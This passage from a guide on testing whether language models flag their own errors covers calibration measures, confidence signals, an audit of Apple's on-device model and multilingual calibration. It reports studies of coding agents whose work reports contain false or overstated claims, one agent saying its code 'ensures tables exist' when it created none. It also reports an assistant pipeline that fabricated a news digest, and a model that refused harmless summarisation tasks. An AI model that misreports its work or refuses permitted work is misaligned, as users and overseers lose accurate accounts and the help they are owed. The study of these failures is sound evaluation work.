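Testers can build items around particular substitutions. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct values returned by tools in recorded shopping workflows with plausible wrong ones, such as a similar but different product, a neighbouring category or the next price range. Each of 167 situations had three versions, one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value and one with an open error message. Across ten models, a plausible wrong value cut task success roughly in half compared with the correct value. Open error messages reduced it less. Because these errors came from outside the model, the result doesn't show how often models make such substitutions themselves, but the same list of substitutions can help graders recognise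 them.

Repeating a question can expose invented detail, as it did with Whisper, but it may not reveal that a model has mistaken a rare case for a common one. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that an agent's wrong fixes for a task were nearly identical across five runs. The obvious reading of the request led away from the real problem, and the agent followed it every time. Using a second model may not help either, because about half of the tasks that misled either GPT-5 or Llama 4 in this way misled both.

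### Programs that run but do the wrong thing

A program that crashes shows the user that something is wrong, but one that runs may give no hint of an error. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happens when a model translates a problem into a formal language for a solver, a program that works out the answer. If the model leaves out the rule that nobody may work two nights in a row, for example, the solver will still produce a timetable, but the timetable may break that rule.

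They sorted the first attempts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at three kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Wrong programs | Wrong programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1,088 | 957 (88.0%) |
| Scheduling and other constraints | 220 | 86 (39.1%) |
| Planning | 187 | 187 (100%) |
| Total | 1,495 | 1,230 (82.3%) |

The total mostly reflects the logic problems, because the team ran each of those three or five times. Faulty benchmark questions, such as ones that give a robot's own name as its location, account for 116 of the 187 planning failures. Excluding those 116 failures, 1,114 of 1,379 wrong programs ran, or about 81%.

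When a program crashes, the error message comes from the solver, and the model may have presented the program with complete certainty. Graders should therefore record separately whether the model gave a warning and whether other software exposed the failure.

Coding agents' reports about their work can also be wrong, even when the agent did change the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations with developers against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69% overstated the success of the work.

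One agent's attempt to repair a database was a confident failure because the agent wrote that its code "ensures tables exist" when the code created none. The code was supposed to add the missing tables, but it discarded every command that began with a comment, and all of the commands began with one. The user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

Yang and colleagues counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They labeled claims that the records couldn't settle "unresolved", which is better than forcing a verdict. Neither they nor Vaccarino and colleagues selected unfamiliar tasks.

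### When an error becomes a story

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. In every incident, the system was failing for between 13 hours and 60 days while its automated checks reported no problem.

| Class | Incidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 1 | Correct code met unexpected behaviour in the operating system |
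| Wrong assumptions | 4 | The code expected files or inputs in a form that didn't match reality |
| Swallowed errors | 5 | An error message disappeared or lost its cause on the way to the owner |
| Fabrication | 4 | The system turned errors or unrelated material into false content |
| Omitted steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | Someone forgot a step, or a diagnostic tool failed and its empty result looked normal |

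Wu calls the fabrications "fail-plausible". In the clearest case, a malformed character in some scraped text caused a request to fail. The logging code then put the error messages where the next step expected findings from the owner's notes. A language model meant to look for common themes in those findings wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it out as a routine digest. The main repair sent log messages to a separate channel so they could no longer reach the model as data.

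A digest like this is a quiet or confident failure depending on its wording. The right response was to report that the notes were unavailable. Red teams can reproduce the situation by making a tool return an error message where the model expects data, then check whether the response mentions the error. They should also find out which component failed. In another of Wu's four cases, the call to the language model had failed, and a simple backup script filled a weekly review with leftover headings.

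A person reading the output eventually caught about 70% of the failures. Wu included only failures that had got past automated tests, so this figure doesn't measure how well those tests work. The collection also leaves out any failure that nobody has noticed yet. Wu owns the system and classified the incidents with an AI assistant, without independent graders, so the classes are more useful than their frequencies.

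### An example with 200 pairs

In this invented example, a red team puts 200 familiar items and their 200 unfamiliar twins to a model in the plain condition.

| Outcome | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no warning | 153 | 90 |
| Right, with a warning (false alarm) | 17 | 30 |
| Flagged failure | 18 | 20 |
| Quiet failure | 6 | 35 |
| Confident failure | 6 | 25 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

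Errors rise from 30 to 80. Flagged errors rise only from 18 to 20, so their share of all errors falls from 60% to 25%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval on that 35-point drop is about ±20 points. Unflagged errors rise from 12 to 60, or from 6% to 30% of all answers.

This 24-point rise occurred because the model made more errors on the unfamiliar items and flagged a smaller share of them. If it had still flagged 60% of its errors, 32 of the 80 would have gone unflagged, or 16% of all answers. The additional errors therefore account for 10 points of the rise, and the lower flagging rate accounts for the other 14.

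The false alarms make the result worse. On familiar items, the model attaches warnings to 60% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. A user who sets aside every answer with a warning keeps 165, of which 93% are right, compared with 85% of all 200. On unfamiliar items, the model attaches warnings to 25% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones. The same user keeps 150 answers, of which 60% are right, the same as for all 200. The total number of warnings rose from 35 to 50, so someone who only counted warnings might conclude the model was suitably cautious with unfamiliar material.

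The team then repeats the unfamiliar items and asks the model for its confidence in each answer. The model gives the same wrong answer on 50 of the 60 unflagged errors, and for 20 of those 50 it states a confidence below 50%. Showing users the stated confidence might help with these 20. But if the model also states a confidence below 50% for about 40% of its right answers, low confidence is no more useful than its warnings were for telling wrong answers from right ones.

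### Where the coding goes wrong

Blanket disclaimers such as "I can make mistakes, so check important information" shouldn't count as warnings. Before sorting the responses, testers should remove any sentence that appears in nearly every response, whether right or wrong.

A specific warning can be just as uninformative. Vaccarino and colleagues asked models to review their own logic programs for mistakes. The models reported problems in all of the wrong programs, but also in 90.6% of the correct ones. About 23% of the programs with a reported problem were wrong, hardly more than the 22% error rate across all programs. Fixed, rule-based checks did better, flagging 95.3% of the wrong programs and 42.6% of the correct ones.

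Word lists are unreliable for detecting warnings, especially across languages. For example, German speakers can express doubt about a date with the verb "dürfte", which a translated list of English hedges could easily miss. Native speakers should therefore code the warnings too.

Any cut-off for "confident" is partly arbitrary. Suppose a model makes 80 errors and states 95% confidence in 30 of them, 90% in 25, 80% in 15 and 60% in 10. A 95% cut-off gives 30 confident failures, a 90% cut-off gives 55, and an 80% cut-off gives 70. Testers should choose the cut-off before they see the results and publish the full distribution of stated confidence. For some models, no cut-off is much use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an on-device Apple model and found that its stated confidence averaged about 99%, whether its answers were right or wrong.

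Verbal scales have cut-offs too. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" in a middle category with plain statements. If they had counted "likely" as a hedge, they would have classified fewer of the wrong answers as unhedged.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people vary substantially in how much doubt they see in the same hedge, so averaging graders' ratings can hide disagreement. Knowing that an answer is wrong may also influence how a grader reads its wording. It is safer to have one grader code doubt and certainty without the answer key, and another use the key to judge whether the warning points to the error.

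Sadi and colleagues had two people independently grade 600 of the responses. The graders' initial agreement on hedging was only 0.498, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring again. Their initial agreement on correctness was good, at 0.853, but both had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers, though the rules put them in a separate category. A later check, partly done with AI, changed 247 labels.

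## Measuring whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A cut-off for "confident" reduces a model's stated confidence to two categories, so testers can learn more from the full range of scores. They should check calibration, which is whether the scores match how often the model is right, and separation, which is whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A user deciding which answers to double-check depends mainly on separation.

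### Three measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Testers sort N answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. If bin m holds nₘ answers,

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|.

AUROC measures separation. Testers pair every right answer with every wrong one and compare the confidence scores within each pair:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs.

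AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC instead of ECE because models often state confidence on a skewed scale.

Coverage and selective accuracy describe what happens if the model answers only when its confidence is at least some threshold t:

coverage = answers with confidence ≥ t / all answers

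selective accuracy = right answers with confidence ≥ t / answers with confidence ≥ t.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, all with 90% confidence, and six are right. The answers share one bin, with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, so the ECE is 30 points. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. If the developer lowers every confidence to 60%, the model becomes perfectly calibrated on these answers and the ECE falls to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.5. A user still can't tell from the confidence scores which four answers are wrong.

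A second model also gets six out of ten right. It states 90% confidence for five right answers and one wrong one, and 70% for one right answer and three wrong ones. Its ECE is

0.6 × |0.833 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.7| = 0.22,

or 22 points. There are 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 15 and ties in eight, so the AUROC is (15 + 4) / 24 = 0.79. If the model gives only its 90% answers, its coverage is 60% and its selective accuracy is 83%. By ECE it looks worse than the first model did after the adjustment, but its confidence is much more useful.

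Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, found the same problem in a real question-answering system. They applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before the softmax. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) had found this correction surprisingly effective. Si and colleagues fitted it on one set of questions and tested it on another, HotpotQA, where the system was right about 25% of the time. The ECE fell from 41.0 to 12.5 points, but every confidence score was now between 10% and 50%, with right and wrong answers mixed together.

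They proposed a different measure, MacroCE, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight:

MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − confidence over right answers + average confidence over wrong answers).

A model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 50 on MacroCE, whatever that confidence is. On HotpotQA, temperature scaling lowered MacroCE only from 45.7 to 45.5.

### Choosing a threshold

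In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) developed a way to use labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold that very probably keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. With an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, they kept errors under 1% while classifying 79% of the test images. The guarantee covers only the mix of inputs tested, so a threshold set on familiar questions comes with no guarantee for unfamiliar ones.

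Selective accuracy also means little without coverage, since a model could reach 100% by answering only one easy question. Testers can plot accuracy against coverage for every threshold, or compare two models at the same coverage. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate, but not always (*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, 2023).

### How the figures can mislead

Grouping answers into confidence bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 81% confidence, all right, and ten at 99%, of which six are right. In a single bin for 80–100%, the average confidence is 90% and the accuracy is 80%, a gap of 10 points. Separate bins would show gaps of 19 and 39 points, for an ECE of 29. The single bin also hides that the model is less accurate when it is more confident, so a stricter confidence threshold would lower the accuracy of the answers that remain.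 *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning makes a model look better calibrated than it is.

Small samples can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. In a bin of ten such answers, its accuracy will still differ from its confidence by about 11 points on average, through chance alone. A red team with 40 questions about obscure towns could easily mistake this noise for poor calibration. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes that ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Testers should therefore report average confidence and accuracy alongside it.

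Pooling familiar and unfamiliar questions can inflate AUROC. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 100 familiar questions and gets 95 right, then states 60% on 100 unfamiliar ones and gets 50 right. Within each group, the AUROC is 0.5. Over all 200 questions it is 0.78, because the model's confidence separates the two groups. That separation helps users decide which kind of question to check, but it doesn't help someone who asks only unfamiliar ones.

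Lucky guesses limit AUROC on multiple-choice questions, because nothing in the model's output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gives a formula for the limit. If a model's accuracy is a and a random guess is right with probability c, the share of questions it actually knows is about K = (a − c) / (1 − c), and

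highest possible AUROC = K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a.

On questions with four options, the limit on AUROC is 0.98 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.83 for one that is right 50% of the time. A model's AUROC could therefore fall by 0.15 on unfamiliar questions just because it guesses more. In Althoubi's tests, one signal reached only 0.605 for Gemma-3-12B on a set of hard science questions, where the limit was 0.735 because about half of the model's right answers were probably guesses.

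### Signals that testers can use

Stated confidence is only one possible source of a score. The others differ in what they cost and what access they need.

| Signal | Access needed | Responses per question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | One, sometimes with a follow-up |
| Hedging words | Text | One |
| Response length | Text | One |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the developer or an open model | One |
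| Agreement between samples | Text | Several |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus a model that compares meanings | About ten |
| Probes | Internal activations, plus labelled answers for training | One |

### Signals from a single response

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to collect. In one version, called P(True), researchers show the model its answer in a follow-up prompt and ask whether it is true. If token probabilities are available, they use the probability of the word "True" as the score.

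Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 questions from TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions. Confidence stated with the answer separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. However, the models made only nine and eight errors, so a single error given high confidence instead of low could have lowered the AUROC by about 0.1. When the team asked about the same answers with an equivalent but differently worded prompt, the confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of them.

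The signal is much weaker in small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, and these depended on the 3% to 13% of responses in which a model stated less than maximum confidence. By contrast, *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested agents on long tasks and found that confidence stated at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85 across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. A red team therefore has to check this signal for each model before using it.

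Hedging words are another signal already present in the model's output. Testers count expressions such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in the response, including the written reasoning if they can see it. Longer responses tend to contain more of them. For Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems, Althoubi found that the count had an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 after he removed the part that length could explain. The count also misses any error that the model states without hedging.

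Response length works as a signal because models tend to write more when a problem is hard. *U-Space* (2026) found that, on four benchmarks, the median length of reasoning was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones. Length can't help much when every answer is short. A model asked when a village chapel was built would probably give a one-line answer whether it was right or wrong. In Althoubi's study, the AUROC for length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. It also fell for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220, when he moved from one mathematics benchmark to four other sets of questions. Token counts are also a poor way to compare length between languages, for the same reason that perplexity is.

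Token probabilities show how strongly the model favoured each token it produced. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalises long answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, while two tokens at 0.7 multiply to 0.49, so the short answer looks more certain. Testers therefore usually average the logarithms of the probabilities, as in the formula for perplexity, which makes the long answer look more certain (−0.11 compared with −0.36). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, points out that even when a model is sure of a fact, it may give each phrasing a low probability because there are many ways to state it.

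A model can also assign high probabilities to a wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three models passages that another model had rewritten to contain plausible errors. On questions that the models usually answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with a misleading one, all three models' internal scores showed less uncertainty about the wrong answers than about the right ones. For a question about a village, a red team could reproduce this by supplying a search result about a different village with the same name.

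A model's reasoning can also make token probabilities misleading. The model may settle on an answer while reasoning, before it writes the final answer, so the probability shows how firmly it settled rather than how likely it is to be right. When Althoubi combined six signals into one score for Qwen3-8B, a high answer probability counted in favour of an answer with reasoning switched off and against it with reasoning switched on. This reversal didn't occur in the 32-billion-parameter version. The weight given to answer probability also depends on the other five signals, so this is weaker evidence than a test of answer probability alone.

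Token probabilities and stated confidence often rise together, but they are not interchangeable with measures of spread across the possible answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) examined one Qwen model in 16 combinations of task and prompt. Stated confidence rose with token-based confidence in 15 of them, but its relationship with spread was weaker and often ran opposite to the expected direction.

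### Signals from several responses

To measure agreement, testers ask the same question several times and calculate the share of new answers that match the original. This works on any model whose output varies, but each extra sample adds to the cost. Three extra samples allow only four scores (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1), so many answers tie. Agreement also misses errors that a model repeats every time (see the next section). In Meyer and colleagues' tests, agreement with three extra samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, well below the AUROCs for stated confidence.

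Exact matching treats "1931" and "It opened in 1931" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it on 30 combinations of model and task in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A language model or a smaller specialised model makes this judgement.
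3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The original version weights answers by their token probabilities, while a simpler one just counts them.

Suppose a model answers the question about the small-town library ten times. Seven answers mean 1931, two mean 1913 and one means 1920. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80.

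If all ten answers meant 1931, the entropy would be zero. Counting each different wording as a separate answer could raise it to as much as ln 10, or about 2.3, even if all ten meant the same thing.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 in their tests, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). The models were from 2023 or earlier, and the team noted that P(True) seemed to improve with model size. The grouping can be wrong. For a question about when a television service launched, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so the model looked uncertain although its answers were compatible. Like embedding distance, grouping may be less reliable in rare languages.

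Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 fairly obscure people, who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. The team extracted 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared new answers with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test included no famous people for comparison, so it doesn't show whether obscurity made detection harder.

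### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. It needs access to those activations and, for training, a set of answers that people or another model have graded. Once trained, it adds almost no computation per question.

Zhou and colleagues compared several kinds of probe with token probabilities, P(True) and one other measure, using three open models and three question sets. A probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. But the best type of probe varied, and choosing it after seeing the results overstates how well probes would work in practice. On TriviaQA, the best probe beat average token probability by only 0.01 to 0.04.

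Probes can also learn patterns that apply only to their training questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier did worse on question sets it hadn't trained on. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, trained probes on either science or trivia questions and tested them on both. On the subject a probe hadn't trained on, the average AUROC across four models fell from 0.91 to 0.89 when a model's errors varied between samples, and from 0.81 to 0.75 when the model repeated the same error in every sample. Both sets are standard benchmarks, so the loss on unfamiliar inputs could be larger.

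Althoubi found little benefit from combining signals. Compared with agreement alone, a combination of six signals raised AUROC by 0.012 when he included the benchmark used to fit it, and gave no gain on the other four. Combined scores were also less well calibrated when moved between models. A score fitted on Gemma-3 models had an ECE of 34 points on Olmo-3 models, compared with 10 points for a score fitted on Olmo-3 itself. Testers should therefore set thresholds separately for each model.

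### An audit of Apple's on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026) applied most of these measures to the language model that Apple lets outside developers build into apps. The model has roughly 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's own device, typically without a server that could check its output. The researchers ran it on a laptop and compared it with three open models of similar size: Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3B.

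They used four sets of items:

- Factual questions from TriviaQA and Global-MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions, about 2,900 in all.
- 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist, and 150 answerable questions as controls.
- 310 emails, news items and technical texts to summarise.
- Trivia questions and school mathematics problems (GSM8K) for comparing the signals, with free-form answers.

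Every model received the same items. The researchers counted an answer as confident if the model stated at least 80% confidence.

| Measure | Apple | Gemma | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| ECE, in points | 70 | 65 | 54 | 57 |
| Factual questions with a confident wrong answer | 68% | 66% | 36% | 54% |
| False premises with a confident invention | 69% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
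| Harmless texts it refused to summarise | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries faithful to the text | 86% | 81% | 74% | 68% |

Apple's model stated an average confidence of 98.8% on the factual questions. Subtracting the ECE of 70.1 points implies that it was right about 29% of the time. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the audit required an exact match with the reference answer. Meyer and colleagues used a similar rule and had to correct three or four verdicts per 100 answers. Stated confidence didn't separate right from wrong answers in the other three models either.

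The model confidently invented answers to 69% of the false-premise questions and refused to answer only 0.7% of the controls. It also refused to summarise 57 of the 310 harmless texts, and Apple's more permissive setting for such tasks changed the outcome for only one. Making the model more cautious overall might reduce invented answers but increase refusals. A language model judged whether the summaries were faithful, and no person checked its verdicts.

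### Do the errors look different to a reader?

The researchers next tested whether anything visible in an answer could warn a user that it was wrong. They took 3,019 short answers that Apple's model had given with high confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. For each answer, they measured 15 visible features, including length, readability, hedging, specific details and stated confidence. They then trained classifiers to predict from these features whether the answer was right.

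A simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.548 and a more flexible one 0.566. The researchers call this statistically equivalent to chance, meaning that it was reliably below 0.60, the lowest value they considered useful. The simple classifier's 95% interval, 0.525 to 0.571, excludes 0.5, so the features carried some information, but far too little to help a user.

The classifier scored slightly lower on Gemma's answers (0.542) than on Apple's (0.548), so the figures don't support the paper's other claim, that the errors of Apple's model were the hardest of the four to detect. The scores for Llama and Ministral were higher, at 0.591 and 0.641.

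This test is worth copying because it needs only the text of the answers. But the audit included no human readers, so it doesn't show how well people would tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who knows the subject may spot an implausible date that a count of words and hedges would miss. Short answers also leave little room for visible differences, so the result may not apply to longer ones.

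### Which signals worked on Apple's model

The comparison of signals used free-form answers, because forcing the model into a fixed output format suppressed its reasoning. One signal, the hedge-to-verify ratio, compares phrases that express doubt with phrases that check the work. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, introduced the ratio and reported AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 for a method based on it on larger reasoning models.

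| Signal | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Both combined | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Agreement was clearly the best signal on both tasks. Among signals from a single response, length was best, at 0.68 on mathematics, but it was useless on trivia. In further checks, the hedge-to-verify ratio added nothing beyond length, so the researchers' earlier method didn't transfer to this model.

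Meyer and colleagues found the reverse on TriviaQA, where stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did. Both studies used trivia questions from the same source, so the difference most likely comes from the models. Stated confidence can't rank answers if a model gives 99% for nearly all of them.

The researchers then had the model answer only when its five samples agreed closely enough. Without this filter, the model answered all 103 trivia questions and got 44 right (43%). With the filter, it answered 29 questions (28%) and got 24 of those right (83%). The filter therefore withheld 54 wrong answers, but also about 20 right ones. Because the model answered only 29 questions, the 95% interval for the 83% accuracy runs from about 65% to 92%.

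On 76 false-premise questions, the filter cut confident inventions from 75% to 3%. Part of this improvement came from withholding most answers of any kind, including 97% of answers to the false-premise questions and 72% of answers to ordinary trivia questions. Scoring rules that penalise needless refusals, covered in the section on declining to answer, would show how much the filter helped. The filter also needs five responses per question, which takes time and battery power on a phone. Developers could loosen the threshold to answer more questions, but more of the answers would be wrong.

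The audit is a preprint about a single model, and the researchers didn't record which software build they tested. Apple can change the model with an update, so anyone repeating the test can't be sure they have the same version. The other three models ran on a hosted service instead of a user's device, which might explain some of their differences from Apple's model.

The audit drew most of its questions from standard benchmarks and had no familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same items, so it demonstrates a method but doesn't measure the effect of a distribution shift. To measure that effect, a red team would need to run the same tests on the familiar and unfamiliar versions in its matched pairs, setting the threshold on the familiar versions and keeping it unchanged for the unfamiliar ones.

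## How confidence signals change in unfamiliar languages and subjects

A threshold set on familiar questions works on unfamiliar ones only if the model's confidence still drops when it is likely to be wrong. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this by changing the language or the subject, with conflicting results. Some confidence signals remained useful, while others lost most of their value.

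### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The team tested the models on whole topics left out of the training, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and easy multiplication.

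The correlation between confidence and accuracy on the held-out topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of this gain may come from a change in how the team collected the predictions. The untrained models wrote a percentage, while a probe read the trained models' predictions from their internal activations. The researchers had no better baseline, because an untrained probe would have produced arbitrary numbers. Still, the comparison doesn't show how much better the models became at stating confidence in words.

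The team also measured how strongly each model favoured one option, whether or not it was the right one:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, H is the entropy and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

On the held-out arithmetic questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On the held-out medical topics, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). This is probably because easy multiplication closely resembles the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set, while ophthalmology is a different subject from anatomy or surgery. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency on science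 and medicine questions.

Across all 38,581 test questions, the correlation between this switch and distance from the training questions was 0.49. The training questions taught the model to predict its own accuracy, not facts about the world. An ordinary question about cooking would be far from all of them, even though the model has read a great deal about the subject. The result therefore concerns questions unlike those used in the confidence training more than it concerns obscure subjects.

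The effect of distance also depends on the probe's position in the network. When the team retrained the models with a probe at the halfway point, the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. Confidence then tracked consistency on most kinds of question, and its correlation with accuracy was only 0.55.

Yax and colleagues suggest that early in training, the models learn to detect how concentrated their own answers are, which they can do for any question. Later they learn how well they tend to do on particular topics, and that knowledge doesn't carry over to other topics.

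### Why a repeated wrong answer looks safe

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The entropy is 0.29 and ln 4 is 1.39, so the consistency is

1 − 0.29 / 1.39 = 0.79.

If the favoured option is right, the model's accuracy on this question is 0.94. If one of the other options is right, the accuracy is 0.02. The consistency is 0.79 in both cases, so a confidence score that follows consistency will be equally high.

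On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was high where its accuracy was close to 1, lower in the middle, and high again on many questions where its accuracy was close to 0. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score for random guessing, even though its accuracy on many questions was lower.

Some unfamiliar inputs are especially likely to produce repeated errors. If a town elected a new mayor after a model's training cutoff, the model may name the old mayor every time, so its answers are wrong but consistent. Low consistency is a more useful warning when a model has read almost nothing about a subject, such as a village's founding year, and may guess a different wrong answer on each attempt.

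The share of errors that repeat can therefore change how useful consistency is. Suppose every right answer and every repeated error has the same high consistency, and all other errors have lower consistency. The AUROC is then

1 − ½ × (share of errors that repeat).

If 10% of errors repeat on familiar questions and 60% do on unfamiliar ones, the AUROC for detecting errors by consistency falls from 0.95 to 0.70, even though consistency still identifies every scattered error. Testers can check for this pattern by asking each question ten times and counting an error as repeated if the model gives the same wrong answer at least nine times. They should then calculate the AUROC separately for repeated and scattered errors.

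The study used compressed versions of small models, which answered without written reasoning. Written reasoning might help a model notice some repeated errors, but it could also lead to the same wrong answer through the same steps each time.

### Calibration in more than 100 languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight model families on human translations of two multiple-choice benchmarks, one with exam questions in 15 languages and the other with reading questions in 122 language varieties. It used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence.

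All eight models separated right from wrong answers less well outside English, with an AUROC 0.06 to 0.16 lower on the exam questions. ECE was higher outside English for every model except Olmo3, which was poorly calibrated everywhere. The gap in ECE was 1.6 points for Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, and 5.5 points for the older Qwen2.5, which covered 29. Wider language coverage may have helped, but Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text.

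The team published detailed exam results for LLaMA3, whose later training was mainly in English, and Aya, which Cohere designed for multilingual use.

| Language | LLaMA3 accuracy | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya accuracy | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 4.6 | 0.80 | 57.4% | 20.7 | 0.75 |
| French | 51.3% | 13.9 | 0.71 | 53.4% | 23.8 | 0.71 |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 28.3 | 0.62 | 42.3% | 30.2 | 0.70 |
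| Swahili | 32.2% | 23.8 | 0.61 | 31.3% | 32.0 | 0.58 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 8.2 | 0.58 | 26.4% | 30.1 | 0.61 |

The paper describes LLaMA3 as underconfident outside English and Aya as overconfident in every language. On a separate set of exam questions covering all the languages, LLaMA3 averaged 36% confidence and 43% accuracy, while Aya averaged 77% and 49%. A warning shown whenever confidence is below 50% would therefore appear too often with LLaMA3 and too rarely with Aya.

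LLaMA3's ECE was lower in Yoruba than in any other language except English. But its accuracy in Yoruba was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and its AUROC was close to chance. Its low confidence roughly matched its poor accuracy, so it is useful as a general warning about Yoruba but not for deciding which Yoruba answers to check.

Group averages are also hard to interpret. LLaMA3's average ECE was 21.7 points in high-resource languages and 23.0 in low-resource ones. The averages are close partly because Yoruba lowers the low-resource average and Chinese, with an ECE of 41.9, raises the high-resource one. LLaMA3's accuracy in Chinese was 23.1%, slightly worse than guessing. Underconfidence can't explain the Chinese ECE, because at that accuracy confidence can be at most 23.1 points too low. Either LLaMA3 was very overconfident in Chinese or something went wrong with that part of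 the test.

The 122-variety benchmark gives clearer evidence that a language's resources matter. LLaMA3's AUROC tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of pages in Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.66).

LLaMA3 was also worse calibrated outside English when it wrote free-form answers. The ECE of its stated confidence was 26.9 points in English and 41.1 in other languages on general-knowledge questions, and 12.8 and 23.8 on MGSM, the school mathematics test. Marking may explain part of the mathematics gap, as it did in the tests by Peter and colleagues, because the team counted an answer as correct only if the last number in the response matched exactly.

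### Information that the final layer loses

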